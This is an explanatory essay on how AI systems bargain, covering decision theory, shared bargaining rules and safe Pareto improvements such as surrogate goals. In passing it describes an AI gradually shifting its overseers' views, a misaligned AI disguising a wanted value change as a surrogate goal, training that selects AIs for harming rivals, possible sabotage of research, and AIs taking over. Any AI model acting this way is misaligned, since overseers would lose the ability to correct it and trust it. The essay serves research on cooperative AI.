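Misunderstandings can arise because people's views about bargaining contain errors. One common error is to assume that whatever one side gains, the other must lose. Suppose a company's managers want early delivery, and so does their supplier, whose warehouse is full, but the managers assume the supplier wants to deliver late. An AI that has learned this assumption along with the managers' goals might pay extra for early delivery, or break off talks over a date that both sides want. An AI could similarly misjudge how bad its overseers would find a particular war, or how they would want it to think through a hard bargaining problem.

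Consultation should catch many of these errors. If an AI misreads its overseers' wishes in one dispute out of ten, and asking them catches nine out of ten such mistakes, only one dispute in a hundred leads to a conflict they didn't want. But this calculation holds only if misreading the overseers and failing to catch the mistake are unrelated, and a single event can cause both. In a crisis that unfolds within seconds, the AI is more likely to make a mistake and has no time to ask. A catastrophe may also leave no overseer able to answer. Or the AI may have unintentionally changed its overseers' views over many conversations, so that they approve of what they would once have rejected.

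Overseers can also cause trouble long before the dispute by locking in a design that can't make credible promises or reveal information safely. The AI may then correctly understand that its overseers want peace and still be unable to achieve it.

An AI can bargain flawlessly for its principals without producing good results for other people. The AIs of two companies could each do what their owners want and agree on a deal that harms the public. Intent alignment makes premise 5 more plausible for the people the AI serves, but whether the premise holds for everyone else depends on what the AI's principals want.

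### Inheriting human habits

Dai's doubts about AIs that learn to bargain from people also apply to AIs that defer to people. Besides people and governments who give in to threats, he mentioned the many films whose heroes do so. He also mentioned Newcomb's problem, a standard test case in decision theory. A player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since the choice can't change what is already in the closed one, but players who reason this way usually leave with only $1,000. Dai thought most philosophers were inclined to take both.

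Even very capable models seem to be influenced by what philosophers think. In one informal test of Newcomb's problem, Anthropic's Claude Fable took both boxes by default. When the tester told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers and consider its own position, it took only one box. If a model's answer depends on which opinions influence it, people who leave such questions to AIs may get answers that reflect their own opinions.

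Kokotajlo agreed that humans are bad at handling threats, but replied that society mostly functions. He thought that if AIs only as good as humans at this took over the world, they would most likely talk, squabble, perhaps fight here and there, and eventually create a stable government. He expected real AIs to do much better. But he agreed that AIs that defer to humans would handle threats roughly as well as humans do, depending on which humans they deferred to. If a really nasty AI conflict did happen, he thought there was a good chance that such deference would be the reason.

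Dai was less reassured by the comparison with human society. People who exploit others today have to keep their workers alive and fairly content, and watch for rebellions. With superintelligence, an exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI loyal to the exploiter and let that AI take over. He also expected many future threats to be unlike anything in human history, so people might handle them even worse than the threats they know. Kokotajlo shared this last concern.

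He did distinguish between learning from humans and deferring to them. A chess student may eventually beat a teacher by studying the teacher's games, but not by asking the teacher to choose every move. Similarly, an AI that learns from the history of human negotiation could in principle become superhuman at negotiating.

Consulting humans therefore has risks as well as benefits. An intent-aligned AI that asks its overseers before every irreversible step will rely on human judgement when the stakes are highest. It could reduce this problem by asking them what they care about, such as how bad they think a war would be, and using its own judgement about how to avoid one. But values and strategy are hard to separate when deciding whether to give in to a threat, because people may value standing firm for its own sake.

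Dai saw two ways to improve on human skill. Developers could have AIs learn from people with better intuitions about such problems, or researchers could work out how philosophical reasoning works so that AIs could improve on it. He noted that a simple theory of philosophical reasoning is much less likely if decision theory has no simple and elegant solution.

### Whether an AI would correct its own decision theory

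A superintelligence might not replace its decision theory with a better one, even if the theory invites exploitation or prevents it from cooperating. DiGiovanni, citing Cooper and others, writes that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting. In *acausal safety fund a team to do research and interventions*, a funding request on Manifund, Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen explain why they think an AI can get stuck with a bad decision theory. Their argument is theoretical, since nobody has yet observed how a superintelligence reflects.

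An AI that uses causal decision theory will correct some of its mistakes. Suppose it learns on Monday that someone will copy it on Tuesday, and the two copies will play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma on Wednesday without any contact. If the AI rewrites itself on Monday to cooperate with its copies, the copy will inherit the change and, with the payoffs from the Kimi experiment, both will get 1 instead of 0. Causal decision theory recommends the rewrite because it causes the better result.

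Now suppose that someone made the copy on Sunday. The AI can no longer affect the copy by rewriting itself on Monday, and it gets one point more by defecting whatever the copy does, so it sees no reason to change. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get 0. An AI that followed evidential decision theory would have cooperated.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes the general result. An agent that starts with causal decision theory (CDT) will rewrite itself to choose, from then on, whatever would have been best according to its causal picture of the world at the moment of the change. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) likewise criticizes CDT for telling an agent to abandon it for future dilemmas but keep using it in those already under way. The agent ends up with a theory that researchers call "son of CDT", which it has no reason to change further. Agents that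 start from other theories can end up with different ones, and each will want its successors to share its outlook.

An AI could keep a flaw like this for a long time because the flaw would rarely show. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) suggests that even a superintelligence might have such stable weaknesses. It notes that the main decision theories usually recommend the same action and tend to disagree only in unusual situations. Results alone also can't settle which theory is correct. The paper imagines a powerful being that destroys anyone who uses some theory X, and any theory would do terribly in that being's presence if it were X.

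The Kimi experiment shows that a model's attitude can change while its understanding stays much the same. The 130 questions on which its answers moved towards the causal theory come from a benchmark called DTBench. According to the research group Epoch AI, DTBench also has 407 questions with objectively correct answers. Kimi still got just under 90% of those right after the training, and any loss of ability was too small to distinguish from chance. Developers who tested only the model's understanding of decision theory would have missed the change.

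People might not correct such an AI either. Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen point out that most people know little about decision theory and can talk to a language model far more easily than to an expert. The overseers who are supposed to check an AI's views may therefore have taken their own views from an earlier AI.

It is less clear how much this could harm bargaining. Two AIs that can read each other's code, or make binding conditional commitments, can cooperate even if they follow causal decision theory. The remaining flaw matters when the AIs' decisions were linked before either thought about the problem and they can't make binding commitments. This could happen if two rival companies used copies of the same model to negotiate for them. The funding proposal is largely about agents that can't affect each other, such as AIs in distant civilisations, though it also predicts that agents that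 follow causal decision theory will be worse at ordinary cooperation. One forum commenter was more than 99% confident that an aligned superintelligence that followed causal decision theory would still turn out well for humanity.

The problem may also shrink if more capable models continue to tend towards evidential decision theory. A commenter on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* argued that companies have huge commercial reasons to make their AIs coordinate well, at least with each other. Another replied that an AI that had only reached son of CDT would meet those needs.

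Developers can at least avoid accidentally training models to defect. The Kimi experiment rewarded each answer for its own score, so defectors got more reward. If a developer instead rewards each pair of models for their total score, two cooperators get 2, a mixed pair gets 1, and two defectors get 0, so training favours cooperation. Developers don't need to know which decision theory is correct to do this, but they do need to realise that the scoring rule affects whether models learn to cooperate.

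### How many AIs it takes to make a rule stick

If AIs can't reliably find a good method by reflecting, training them all to use the same one looks more attractive. A rule that enough AIs follow becomes a focal point, an option that each picks because it expects the others to pick it. Drescher guessed that training a third of AIs might be enough, or perhaps only those from particularly prominent projects. She thought people would lose the chance to do this once companies had finalised the training data for the AIs that will take over the world.

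The example with the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can test her guess. A party using Nash asks for 6 as A and 8 as B, while a party using Kalai-Smorodinsky asks for 6.67 in either role. The demands are incompatible only when A uses Kalai-Smorodinsky and B uses Nash. Suppose that AIs meet at random, take each role equally often, and get what they ask for if the demands are compatible and 0 otherwise.

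Let *x* be the share of AIs that follow Kalai-Smorodinsky. A Nash follower always gets 6 as A, and as B it gets 8 unless it meets a Kalai-Smorodinsky follower, in which case it gets nothing. Its average is ½ × 6 + ½ × 8(1 − *x*) = 7 − 4*x*. A Kalai-Smorodinsky follower always gets 6.67 as B, but as A it gets 6.67 only when it meets another Kalai-Smorodinsky follower, so it averages 3.33 + 3.33*x*. The averages are equal when *x* is exactly one half.

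| Share following Kalai-Smorodinsky | Average for a Nash follower | Average for a Kalai-Smorodinsky follower |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7.00 | 3.33 |
| one third | 5.67 | 4.44 |
| one half | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| two thirds | 4.33 | 5.56 |
| all | 3.00 | 6.67 |

If one third of AIs followed Kalai-Smorodinsky, an AI choosing between the two rules would still do better with Nash. Each new AI that chose Nash would make Kalai-Smorodinsky less attractive to the next, and the campaign would fail. Once more than half follow Kalai-Smorodinsky, the same process makes it more attractive instead.

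A newcomer that isn't limited to these two rules would be even harder to persuade to follow one of them. It could always make the smaller demand, asking for 6 as A and 6.67 as B. These demands are compatible with whatever the others ask for, so it would average 6.33 however many AIs follow each rule. Developers would have to get more than 90% of AIs to follow Kalai-Smorodinsky, or more than 83% to follow Nash, before following that rule would do better than this.

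A population of cautious AIs would not stay cautious either. An AI that asked for 6.67 as A and 8 as B would average 7.33, and others would copy it until AIs making these demands began to meet each other and get nothing.

Training a third of the AIs could be enough under other conditions. Suppose that only AIs with the same rule can agree, that every agreement is worth 6, and that the untrained two thirds are split evenly among four other rules. Because the untrained AIs are divided, a newcomer averages 2 by joining the trained third and only 1 by joining any other group.

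Drescher's alternative guess, about prominent projects, is also reasonable, because an AI's choice of rule should depend on how often it will meet others that follow that rule. An AI choosing between Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky should adopt the one used by a fifth of all AIs if that fifth takes part in 60% of its negotiations. A few companies may well dominate important negotiations in this way.

Another advantage of an established focal point is that even AIs with no loyalty to it can have a selfish reason to follow it. For example, a paperclip maximiser has such a reason if it expects 95% of its counterparts to follow Kalai-Smorodinsky. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni doubted that training could control in detail how a misaligned AI bargains, but other AIs' expectations might influence some of what training can't. However, somebody first has to get enough AIs to follow the rule for this incentive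 to exist, and until then the AIs that follow it out of loyalty are at a disadvantage.

### What could go wrong with a shared rule

If everyone else's AIs followed Nash, the first developer to train an AI on Kalai-Smorodinsky would have an AI that averaged 3.33 instead of 7. No company would accept that loss alone, so several would have to switch together, or a government would have to make them. If no rule were common yet, the first developer to adopt Kalai-Smorodinsky would lose less but would also do less to persuade others.

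AIs that follow the same rule can still make incompatible demands if they disagree about the facts it depends on. In the earlier case where A can lower B's utility by 8 if talks fail, Kalai-Smorodinsky gives A 7.37 and B 5.26. If B does not believe the threat or refuses to recognise it, A asks for 7.37 and B for 6.67, and both get nothing. Developers would therefore have to agree on much more than which rule to use, including what counts as the disagreement point.

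If B does recognise the threat, it gives up 1.41, so training AIs to apply the rule faithfully encourages rivals to acquire such weapons. Designers could tell their AI to ignore weapons built to extract concessions, but the AI would then need a way to identify them, just as Samin's driver needs to tell which boulders somebody pushed.

Developers might also make a poor choice permanent. In the example, an AI that takes both roles equally often averages 7 if everyone follows Nash and 6.67 if everyone follows Kalai-Smorodinsky. So if everyone followed Kalai-Smorodinsky, all such AIs would gain from switching together, but one that switched alone would fall to 3. Very capable AIs could perhaps arrange a joint switch, as long as all of them expected to gain. Any AIs that were always in the role of A would lose from the switch and would have a reason to block it.

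Rival developers might not choose the same rule. If one company trains half of all AIs on Nash and another trains the other half on Kalai-Smorodinsky, a quarter of all meetings end with nothing and everyone averages 5. If neither company had trained its AIs on a rule and all had made the smaller demands, everyone would have averaged 6.33. So a campaign to establish a rule can do harm if it provokes a competing one. Choosing at random, as Drescher suggested, might make it easier for companies to agree, but they would still have to agree to use the same coin toss.

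Some researchers looked for a less rigid solution before language models were commonly used as negotiators. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) experimented with small learning agents in simple games. Training methods that usually led to cooperation failed when separately trained agents had learned different norms. When the researchers let agents follow several norms and adapt to their counterpart's, the agents cooperated much more often.

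Flexibility also made the agents easier to exploit. In the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky example, if A accepts either rule, it avoids getting nothing when B insists on Nash, but it gets 6 instead of 6.67. If rivals learn that A accepts both, they have a reason to insist on whichever suits them. If A refuses to adapt, it keeps its bargaining position but fails to reach agreement more often. Stastny and colleagues concluded that adaptable norms cannot remove this trade-off.

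Clifton, who worked on that paper, and others at the Center on Long-Term Risk have since put more effort into SPIs, which don't require the parties to agree on what is fair. DiGiovanni tests only for clear mistakes, partly because training meant to prevent a particular error could have large, harmful side effects.

Developers can also remove some causes of conflict without choosing a bargaining rule. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni give the example of a company that trains several AIs side by side and keeps whichever scores highest. Suppose one of these AIs can either raise its own score by 3 or lower its only rival's by 5. Lowering the rival's score gives it the bigger lead, so the company will tend to select AIs that harm others, and those AIs may keep that tendency after training. If the company instead judges each AI by its own score alone, an AI gains nothing by harming its rival. This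 change could help even if the company fails to give the AI the intended goals, as long as the company makes it before the AI has settled on goals of its own.

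## Making failed bargaining less costly: safe Pareto improvements

Rival AIs may still make incompatible demands, whatever their developers train them to do. With a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), the parties bargain as they would have anyway, but they arrange beforehand for a failure to do less damage. SPIs are the most developed proposal for how humans could help without choosing a bargaining solution.

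The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term in 2022. In their version, people send delegates to play a game for them and can't predict how the delegates will play. They look for new instructions that are certain to leave everyone at least as well off as the old ones. DiGiovanni uses a more general definition. Let *p* be a list with one strategy for each party, and let *P* be the set of all the lists under consideration. A transformation *f*, which turns each list into another, is an SPI on *P* if

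*uᵢ*(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *uᵢ*(*p*) for every party *i* and every *p* in *P*,

where *uᵢ* is the payoff of party *i*.

In the first game of Chicken, a lone swerver gets −1, the other driver gets 1, and each gets −10 if they crash. Replacing the whole game with a coin toss is not an SPI, because a driver who would have won 1 in the game gets only 0 on average from the toss. But suppose the drivers agree that their cars will brake automatically if both drive on, and that a coin toss will then decide who counts as having swerved. This changes only the payoffs when both drive on, from −10 each to an average of 0 each. Neither driver does worse, whatever they had planned, so the agreement is an SPI. They can accept it even if each is sure of winning, and they don't need to agree on what would be fair.

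The definition compares results for the same original strategies, but the drivers might choose different strategies once they know about the brakes. Much of the debate about SPIs concerns this possibility.

### Giving threats a harmless target

The idea of safe Pareto improvements began with surrogate goals, which are meant to deflect threats. An agent adopts a surrogate goal by starting to care about something it did not originally value, in the hope that others will threaten that instead. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* compares the new goal to a honeypot. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post, and Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

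Suppose A protects a city, and B threatens to destroy it unless A pays 45. Losing the city would cost A 100, and destroying it would cost B 10. If A is 70% likely to pay, B's expected gain from the threat is 0.7 × 45 − 0.3 × 10 = 28.5, and A's expected loss is 0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 100 = 61.5.

Now suppose A hands over to a successor that also cares about a worthless statue, and that responds to threats against the statue exactly as it would to threats against the city. B would lose only 9 by smashing the statue, so threatening it is worth 0.7 × 45 − 0.3 × 9 = 28.8 to B, slightly more than threatening the city. If the successor refuses to pay, B smashes the statue, which A never valued, and the city is safe. By A's original values, the expected loss falls to 0.7 × 45 = 31.5.

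B has to believe the successor will take threats against the statue seriously. If B thinks such a threat is only 69% likely to work, the threat is worth about 28.3, and B goes back to threatening the city. DiGiovanni suggests compensating the threatener for this risk with a target it would lose less by attacking. If B lost only 5 by smashing the statue, the threat would be worth 29.5 even with a 69% chance of working.

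B's position is also stronger when attacking the target would harm B less. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) analyses this with the Nash solution. If the threat is fully credible, the Nash payment is half the difference between what the threatened party and the threatener would each lose if it were carried out. For the city, this is (100 − 10)/2 = 45. For a statue that the successor values just as much, the payment is 45.5 if B would lose 9 by smashing it, and 47.5 if B would lose 5. A would still gain from the change, but less than before.

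A may also not know B's costs. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann names private information as one of two main obstacles. If smashing the statue would actually cost B 12, the threat against it is worth 27.9 to B, so B continues to threaten the city. A can guard against this mistake by choosing a target that is almost certainly less costly for B to attack, but A must then expect higher demands.

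According to DiGiovanni, it is enough for A to commit to giving in to threats against the statue as often as it would to comparable threats against the city. A doesn't need to change its values as a whole.

### Keeping the demands and replacing the war

Renegotiation is another kind of SPI. The parties make their usual demands, and if the demands clash, they switch to a milder form of conflict that both have accepted in advance. For example, they could simulate a war and honour the result. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent, though an imperfect one.

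In the dispute over $100 where A would win a war 70% of the time, the parties could instead hold a lottery that gives A a 70% chance of the whole sum. Each saves the $20 that the war would have cost it, and the odds still reflect their relative strength.

DiGiovanni gives a more extreme example. Two agents, A and B, are negotiating over whose values a new superintelligence will have, and each submits a program to a central server. A's program demands a 50% share. B's program demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B's program sets off the device.

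Suppose each percentage point is worth 1 to the party that gets it, doomsday is worth −100 to each party, and a struggle for control without the doomsday device is worth 15 to each. Both parties can add a clause to their programs: "If the other program also has this clause and our demands clash, fight for control without doomsday devices." A still demands 50 and B still demands 80, so they fail to agree, but each gets 15 instead of −100.

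An agreement giving A 20 and B 80 would have been much better for both. But neither has had to lower its demand or accept the other's idea of fairness. DiGiovanni considers this an advantage over other ways of reducing conflict. An AI trained to demand less becomes easier to exploit, and one trained to demand more gets into more fights.

### A guarantee that parties accept for their own reasons

An SPI helps only if the parties adopt it, and each might prefer a different one. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé show that under certain assumptions, each party has its own reason to take part, and no party then ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded.

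In one of their examples, two AI assistants arrange a meeting between Ann and Ben. The first slot is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Ben, the second is worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Ben, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Either person would get 1 if their assistant conceded fully, so the result guarantees each of them at least 1.

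When their demands clash, each assistant submits a list of outcomes it would accept instead. If the lists overlap, a fixed rule picks a shared outcome, chosen so that no other shared outcome is better for both Ann and Ben. If the lists don't overlap, the original clash stands. Ann's assistant can safely list every outcome that is worth at least 1 to her and exactly 1 to Ben, including lotteries. Ben's can do the same with the roles reversed. The third slot is on both lists, so Ann and Ben meet then.

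Ann's assistant has a selfish reason to list these outcomes. Ann gets at least 1 instead of 0 if Ben's assistant accepts one of them, and nothing changes if it accepts none. The list doesn't reward Ben for holding out, because he gets no more than he would by conceding. Ann's assistant must be able to adjust its list after reading the other program, because an outcome that helps against a stubborn opponent could replace a better one against a generous opponent.

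The same reasoning doesn't take the assistants all the way to an efficient deal. Suppose Ann's assistant also listed a coin toss between the first two slots, worth 2 to each person. If Ben's assistant would have accepted the first slot, the rule might now pick the coin toss, and Ann would get 2 instead of 3. An assistant that is confident enough of winning will leave the coin toss out. Extra rounds don't necessarily help, because each assistant may offer only tiny improvements while it waits for the other to make a big concession at the end.

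The guarantee's value depends on what a party would get by conceding everything. Ann or Ben would still get a usable meeting. In a dispute over a single prize, a party that concedes everything gets nothing, so the parties could waste the whole prize without violating the guarantee. It would rule out only outcomes worse than getting nothing, such as doomsday. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton apply the guarantee to mutually assured destruction in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. It prevents annihilation if both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated.

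Yudkowsky's lists of ever less attractive deals lead to the same minimum if everyone uses them, but Macé and colleagues point out that he did not prove each agent would choose to use them.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The parties choose their programs independently of each other.
- Each is certain that the others will run the programs they submit.
- They know each other's options and payoffs.
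- None of them expects others to bargain harder against it because it is willing to renegotiate.
- A party that expects to do equally well with or without renegotiation chooses to allow it.

Macé and colleagues think the result extends easily to cases with private information, where programs could disclose secrets conditionally. DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests the parties may not have to choose independently, though this still needs careful checking.

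The assumption that nobody will bargain harder because of the fallback is the most doubtful. The programs used in the proof offer the fallback to any opponent that renegotiates, however aggressively it bargains, a flaw DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with noticing. Suppose Ben's assistant can accept the coin toss, worth 2 to Ben, or hold out for the second slot, worth 3, and gets nothing if holding out fails. Holding out is then worthwhile only if it works more than two times in three. If Ann's program guarantees Ben at least 1 anyway, holding out is worthwhile if it works more than half the time. DiGiovanni expects that offering the fallback only to opponents who don't exploit it would solve this, but he hasn't yet confirmed that the proof would still work.

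### When cheaper failure invites bolder demands

Insurers face a similar problem when people with fire insurance become careless with candles. In the doomsday example, suppose B can demand either 50, which A will certainly accept, or 80. If refusal means doomsday, demanding 80 is the better choice only if B is more than 83% sure that A will give in. If refusal leads to the milder struggle, 54% is enough.

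If B puts the chance at 70%, the clause leads B to raise its demand from 50 to 80. If B's estimate is right, A then averages 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 15 = 18.5, whereas each party would have got 50 without the clause. The clause is still an SPI, because it makes neither party worse off for any given pair of demands, but A ends up worse off because the clause changed B's demand.

DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions that might prevent this. Under participation independence, an agent demands what it would have demanded if the other party hadn't taken part in the SPI. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had *known* beforehand that the other party wouldn't take part.

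If B can't see whether A has added the clause, B satisfies participation independence. It demands 80 because it expects A to have the clause, and it would make the same demand if A had secretly left it out. A therefore does better to include the clause, because without it failed bargaining leads to doomsday instead of the struggle. But B violates foreknowledge independence, because it would have demanded only 50 if it had known A would leave the clause out. If B has misjudged A, its higher demand can cause the catastrophe the clause was supposed to prevent.

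This suggests that participation independence can give A a reason to join without protecting it from bolder demands. DiGiovanni isn't sure how to make a precise case for requiring foreknowledge independence, but some SPI researchers consider it important. Foreknowledge independence would also ensure that giving an AI an SPI doesn't change what it demands from AIs that refuse to use one.

Developers who want foreknowledge independence may need to have A adopt the statue as a surrogate goal before it decides how to answer threats. The successor that makes the decision will then care about losing the statue. If A decides first, it knows that a refusal will lead only to the loss of a statue it doesn't care about, so it may refuse more often. B then has less reason to accept the statue as a target.

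B also has to check what A would have done without the SPI, as Clippy does with Friendly. Surrogate goals might make this easier, because if A hands all its bargaining to a successor that really cares about the statue, B may only need to verify the successor's goals. DiGiovanni lists this as an open question.

An AI might check only whether another AI uses SPIs, and not read its program closely, for fear of learning something that weakens its own bargaining position. It could then demand more from every AI that uses them. In that case, being willing to renegotiate would leave an AI worse off even if its own demands hadn't changed.

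The parties may also want different SPIs. In the dispute over $100, A might accept only a lottery that gives it a 70% chance, while B insists on even odds. If neither gives way, they fight the real war. The 2024 result partly solves this problem by ensuring a minimum that doesn't depend on which SPI each party prefers. Above that minimum, the parties can still disagree about which SPI to use, though less may be at stake.

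Oesterheld has pointed out another gap in the justification for SPIs. Showing that an SPI beats the parties' default strategies doesn't show that they should adopt it, because some other strategy might be better than both. In the city example, A expects to lose 61.5 by default and 31.5 with the statue. But if A visibly committed never to pay, B might make no threat at all, and A would lose nothing.

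DiGiovanni's answer is to look for transformations that improve *any* strategy the parties might choose, including this one. If A commits never to pay and B carries out its threat anyway, A is still better off if the threat is against a statue. A therefore doesn't have to choose between being firm and using an SPI, because it can decide how firm to be and then add the SPI. The 2024 paper aims to show this for renegotiation. Oesterheld also suggests adopting the surrogate goal first and making all other commitments afterwards.

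### Agreements that outsiders can check

So far, the parties have needed to inspect each other's programs or goals. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) looks for SPIs based on promises that an observer can check afterwards from the parties' behaviour. Courts or a party's reputation could enforce such promises, and human negotiators could use them too, since checking them doesn't require reading anyone's mind.

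In their main example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part of it by diplomatic announcement or by sending its navy. If both announce, they share control. If only one sends its navy, that country wins, and if both do, they fight a war. Each could also claim the whole seaway, including the other's waters, but by default neither does, because doing so alone would provoke international outrage.

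Instead of acting, each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, having agreed in advance what they will do for each combination. If only A writes "navy", for instance, they hold a lottery over the whole seaway. There is a two-in-three chance that the result is worth 8 to A and −1 to B, and a one-in-three chance that it is worth −1 to A and 8 to B, so on average A gets 5 and B gets 2.

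| A's and B's choices | Payoffs in the original dispute | Average payoffs with the paper game |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| A chooses navy, B announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| A chooses announcement, B navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both choose navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each payoff is now 0.6 times what it was, plus 2. (The paper prints −5.5 for the last case, but its formula gives −4.) No outcome is worse for either country, and some are better. Multiplying a party's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which choices are best for it, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume each country will write down what it would have done anyway.

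This avoids the insurance problem. In the original dispute, a country does better by sending the navy if it is more than about 77% sure that the other will only announce, and the threshold for writing "navy" in the paper game is the same. But this requires failure to remain fairly painful. To bring the last outcome to −4, the countries toss a coin between sharing control and fighting a real war, so half of the wars still happen.

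Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, propose a way for players to avoid a conflict while still bearing its losses. They consider a game of Chicken in which both drivers get 3 if they swerve, a lone swerver gets 1 while the other gets 5, and a crash gives each −9. The drivers write down their moves and sell a security to an outside bettor. If both write "dare" (don't swerve), they don't crash but instead carry out an outcome worth 6 in total and pay the bettor 24. This leaves each of them with −9, as if they had crashed.

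If the bettor expects each driver to dare one time in six, which is one equilibrium of this game, the security is worth 24 × 1/36 = 2/3. The drivers split this price and keep it whatever happens. Their incentives in the game are unchanged, but there are no crashes. If they behave as the bettor expects, their combined average payoff rises from 5⅓ to 6, the highest total possible in the game.

The scheme assumes that the drivers can pay an amount as bad for them as a crash, and that something forces them to pay it. Two companies with a contract might manage this, but two AIs that would otherwise fight for control of the world might have nobody to enforce the payment. The drivers also mustn't change how they play because of the sale, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest hiding the price from them until the game is over.

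To find out how often SPIs are available, they generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, with three to nine options per player. Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method of giving delegates different goals produced an SPI in about 6% of the games, and plain paper games did so in 9%. When the players could also pay each other, the share rose to 46%, although in most of those games only one player could gain.

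Payments also made it harder to agree on which SPI to use. Both players could gain but preferred different SPIs in 8% of all games with payments, compared with 3% for plain paper games and 0.2% for the original method. The games were random tables of numbers, unlike real disputes, so these figures are better for comparing methods than for predicting how often an SPI would be available to AIs.

### Whether AIs would adopt SPIs unaided

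Baker's objection seems especially strong here. If an arrangement makes every party better off by its own standards, a superintelligence has a strong reason to find and use it. DiGiovanni largely agrees, writing that "SPIs will likely be used by default". Humans have already published the basic idea, so a superintelligence wouldn't have to invent it.

He argues for working on SPIs now because early AIs or their developers could accidentally make them unusable. An AI might hastily bind itself to trigger a doomsday device whenever anyone refuses its demand, with no exception for milder alternatives. A wiser successor could then be unable to renegotiate, even if it understood how. An early AI could also leave others with no reason to take part in an SPI, for instance by raising its demands because it expects the SPI to make any conflict less harmful.

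Well-meant safety rules could have a similar effect. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, developers strictly forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody could approve a surrogate goal, so the AI could never adopt one. The developers could have avoided this by letting the AI adopt a surrogate goal if it couldn't consult any humans.

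This example is less worrying than it appears. By the time the ban matters, the war has already killed everyone, though an opponent could still threaten other things that people cared about. The ban also blocks only some SPIs, since an AI can renegotiate, or commit to treating threats against a statue like threats against a city, without changing its values. A misaligned AI could misuse any exception to the ban by describing a change it wants as a surrogate goal, though DiGiovanni considers that risk minimal because the exception is so narrow. Still, the example shows that developers can rule out an SPI without having heard of one, and that a single clause may be enough to keep it available.

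It is harder to say which commitments an early AI should avoid. Advice to wait would prevent hasty threats, but surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. If SPIs turn out to be harder to agree on once one side has moved, an AI that waits too long could also lose the chance to use them. DiGiovanni wants to settle such questions before recommending anything demanding, and for now he mainly proposes easy precautions. For example, developers could include good material on SPIs in training data, and AIs and their overseers could consult a checklist of ways to lose the chance to use SPIs.

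How much this could achieve depends on how likely AIs are to keep the option without human help. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance of a catastrophic conflict that an SPI would have made harmless, and that AIs would use one nine times out of ten without help. The remaining risk is 0.5%, so human work that halved it would have a 1 in 400 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If AIs would use one only six times out of ten, the remaining risk would be 2%, and halving it would have a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a catastrophe. DiGiovanni gives no such figures, but he argues that the stakes are large enough to justify the effort even though the default outcome is probably good.

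DiGiovanni acknowledges that a checklist would help little if most of the danger comes from commitment races. He is not too worried that AIs helping with the research will deliberately sabotage it, since even a misaligned AI has no clear reason to spoil an arrangement that would benefit it too.
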